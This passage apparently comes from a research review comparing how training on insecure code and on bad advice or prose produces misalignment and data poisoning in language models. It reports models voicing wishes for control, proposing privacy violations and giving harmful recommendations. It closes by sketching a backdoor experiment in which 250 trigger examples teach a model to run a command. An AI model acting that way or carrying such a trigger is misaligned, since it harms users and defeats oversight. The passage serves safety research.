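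The available experiments suggest that bad prose harms a model's conduct outside coding more than bad code does. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested, it took a much smaller share of bad health advice than of insecure code to cause misalignment. They attribute this difference to how they produced the advice data, not to anything special about code. Models trained on insecure code also tend to answer questions with more code, which the grading did not count as misaligned.

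The two kinds of data also led to different misbehaviour, which a single score does not show. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned wanting control or proposed violating someone's privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 data sets on eight open models with the same training settings. Models trained on incorrect financial advice gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 18% of the time on average, compared with 0% for models trained on insecure code. But on a separate test of discrimination, insecure code raised the models' rate of bad answers by 18% of the gap between the original rate and the maximum.

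Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each data set, so chance may account for some of the differences. They also removed test questions from the same field as the training data, such as requests for malware after training on insecure code. This suits a study of how misbehaviour spreads to other fields, but it leaves out the situations where a model trained on insecure code would be most likely to misbehave.

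In the most closely matched comparison of code and prose, the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues described earlier, the same bad content had a weaker effect when presented as code. Because the content was the same, differences in how people generate advice and programs cannot explain the result. Bad code therefore seems less likely than bad advice to change how a chatbot treats its users, though this may not hold for coding agents.

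### The missing comparison

All of these comparisons used fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) comes close to an equal test of poisoning in code and prose. It used three sets of 5,000 examples, in which between 0% and 2% of the examples were harmful answers in the first set, biased news articles in the second and vulnerable code in the third. But the harmless examples were passages from books in the first two sets and safe code in the third, and each set aimed at a different kind of misbehaviour. This design can't show whether a given amount of poison does more harm in code or in prose.

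No published experiment appears to have put equal amounts of pollution or poison into the code and the prose of a pretraining corpus and measured the same outcome. Researchers could do this at a small scale by pretraining two copies of a model on the same mixture of code and web text. They would add 250 shell scripts to one model's data and 250 tutorials of the same length to the other's, both written to teach the model to run a harmless command after a trigger. After identical later training, they could count how often each model ran the command. A second pair of models, one trained with added untested machine-written code and the other with an equal amount of untested machine-written prose, would show which kind of pollution reduces ability more.
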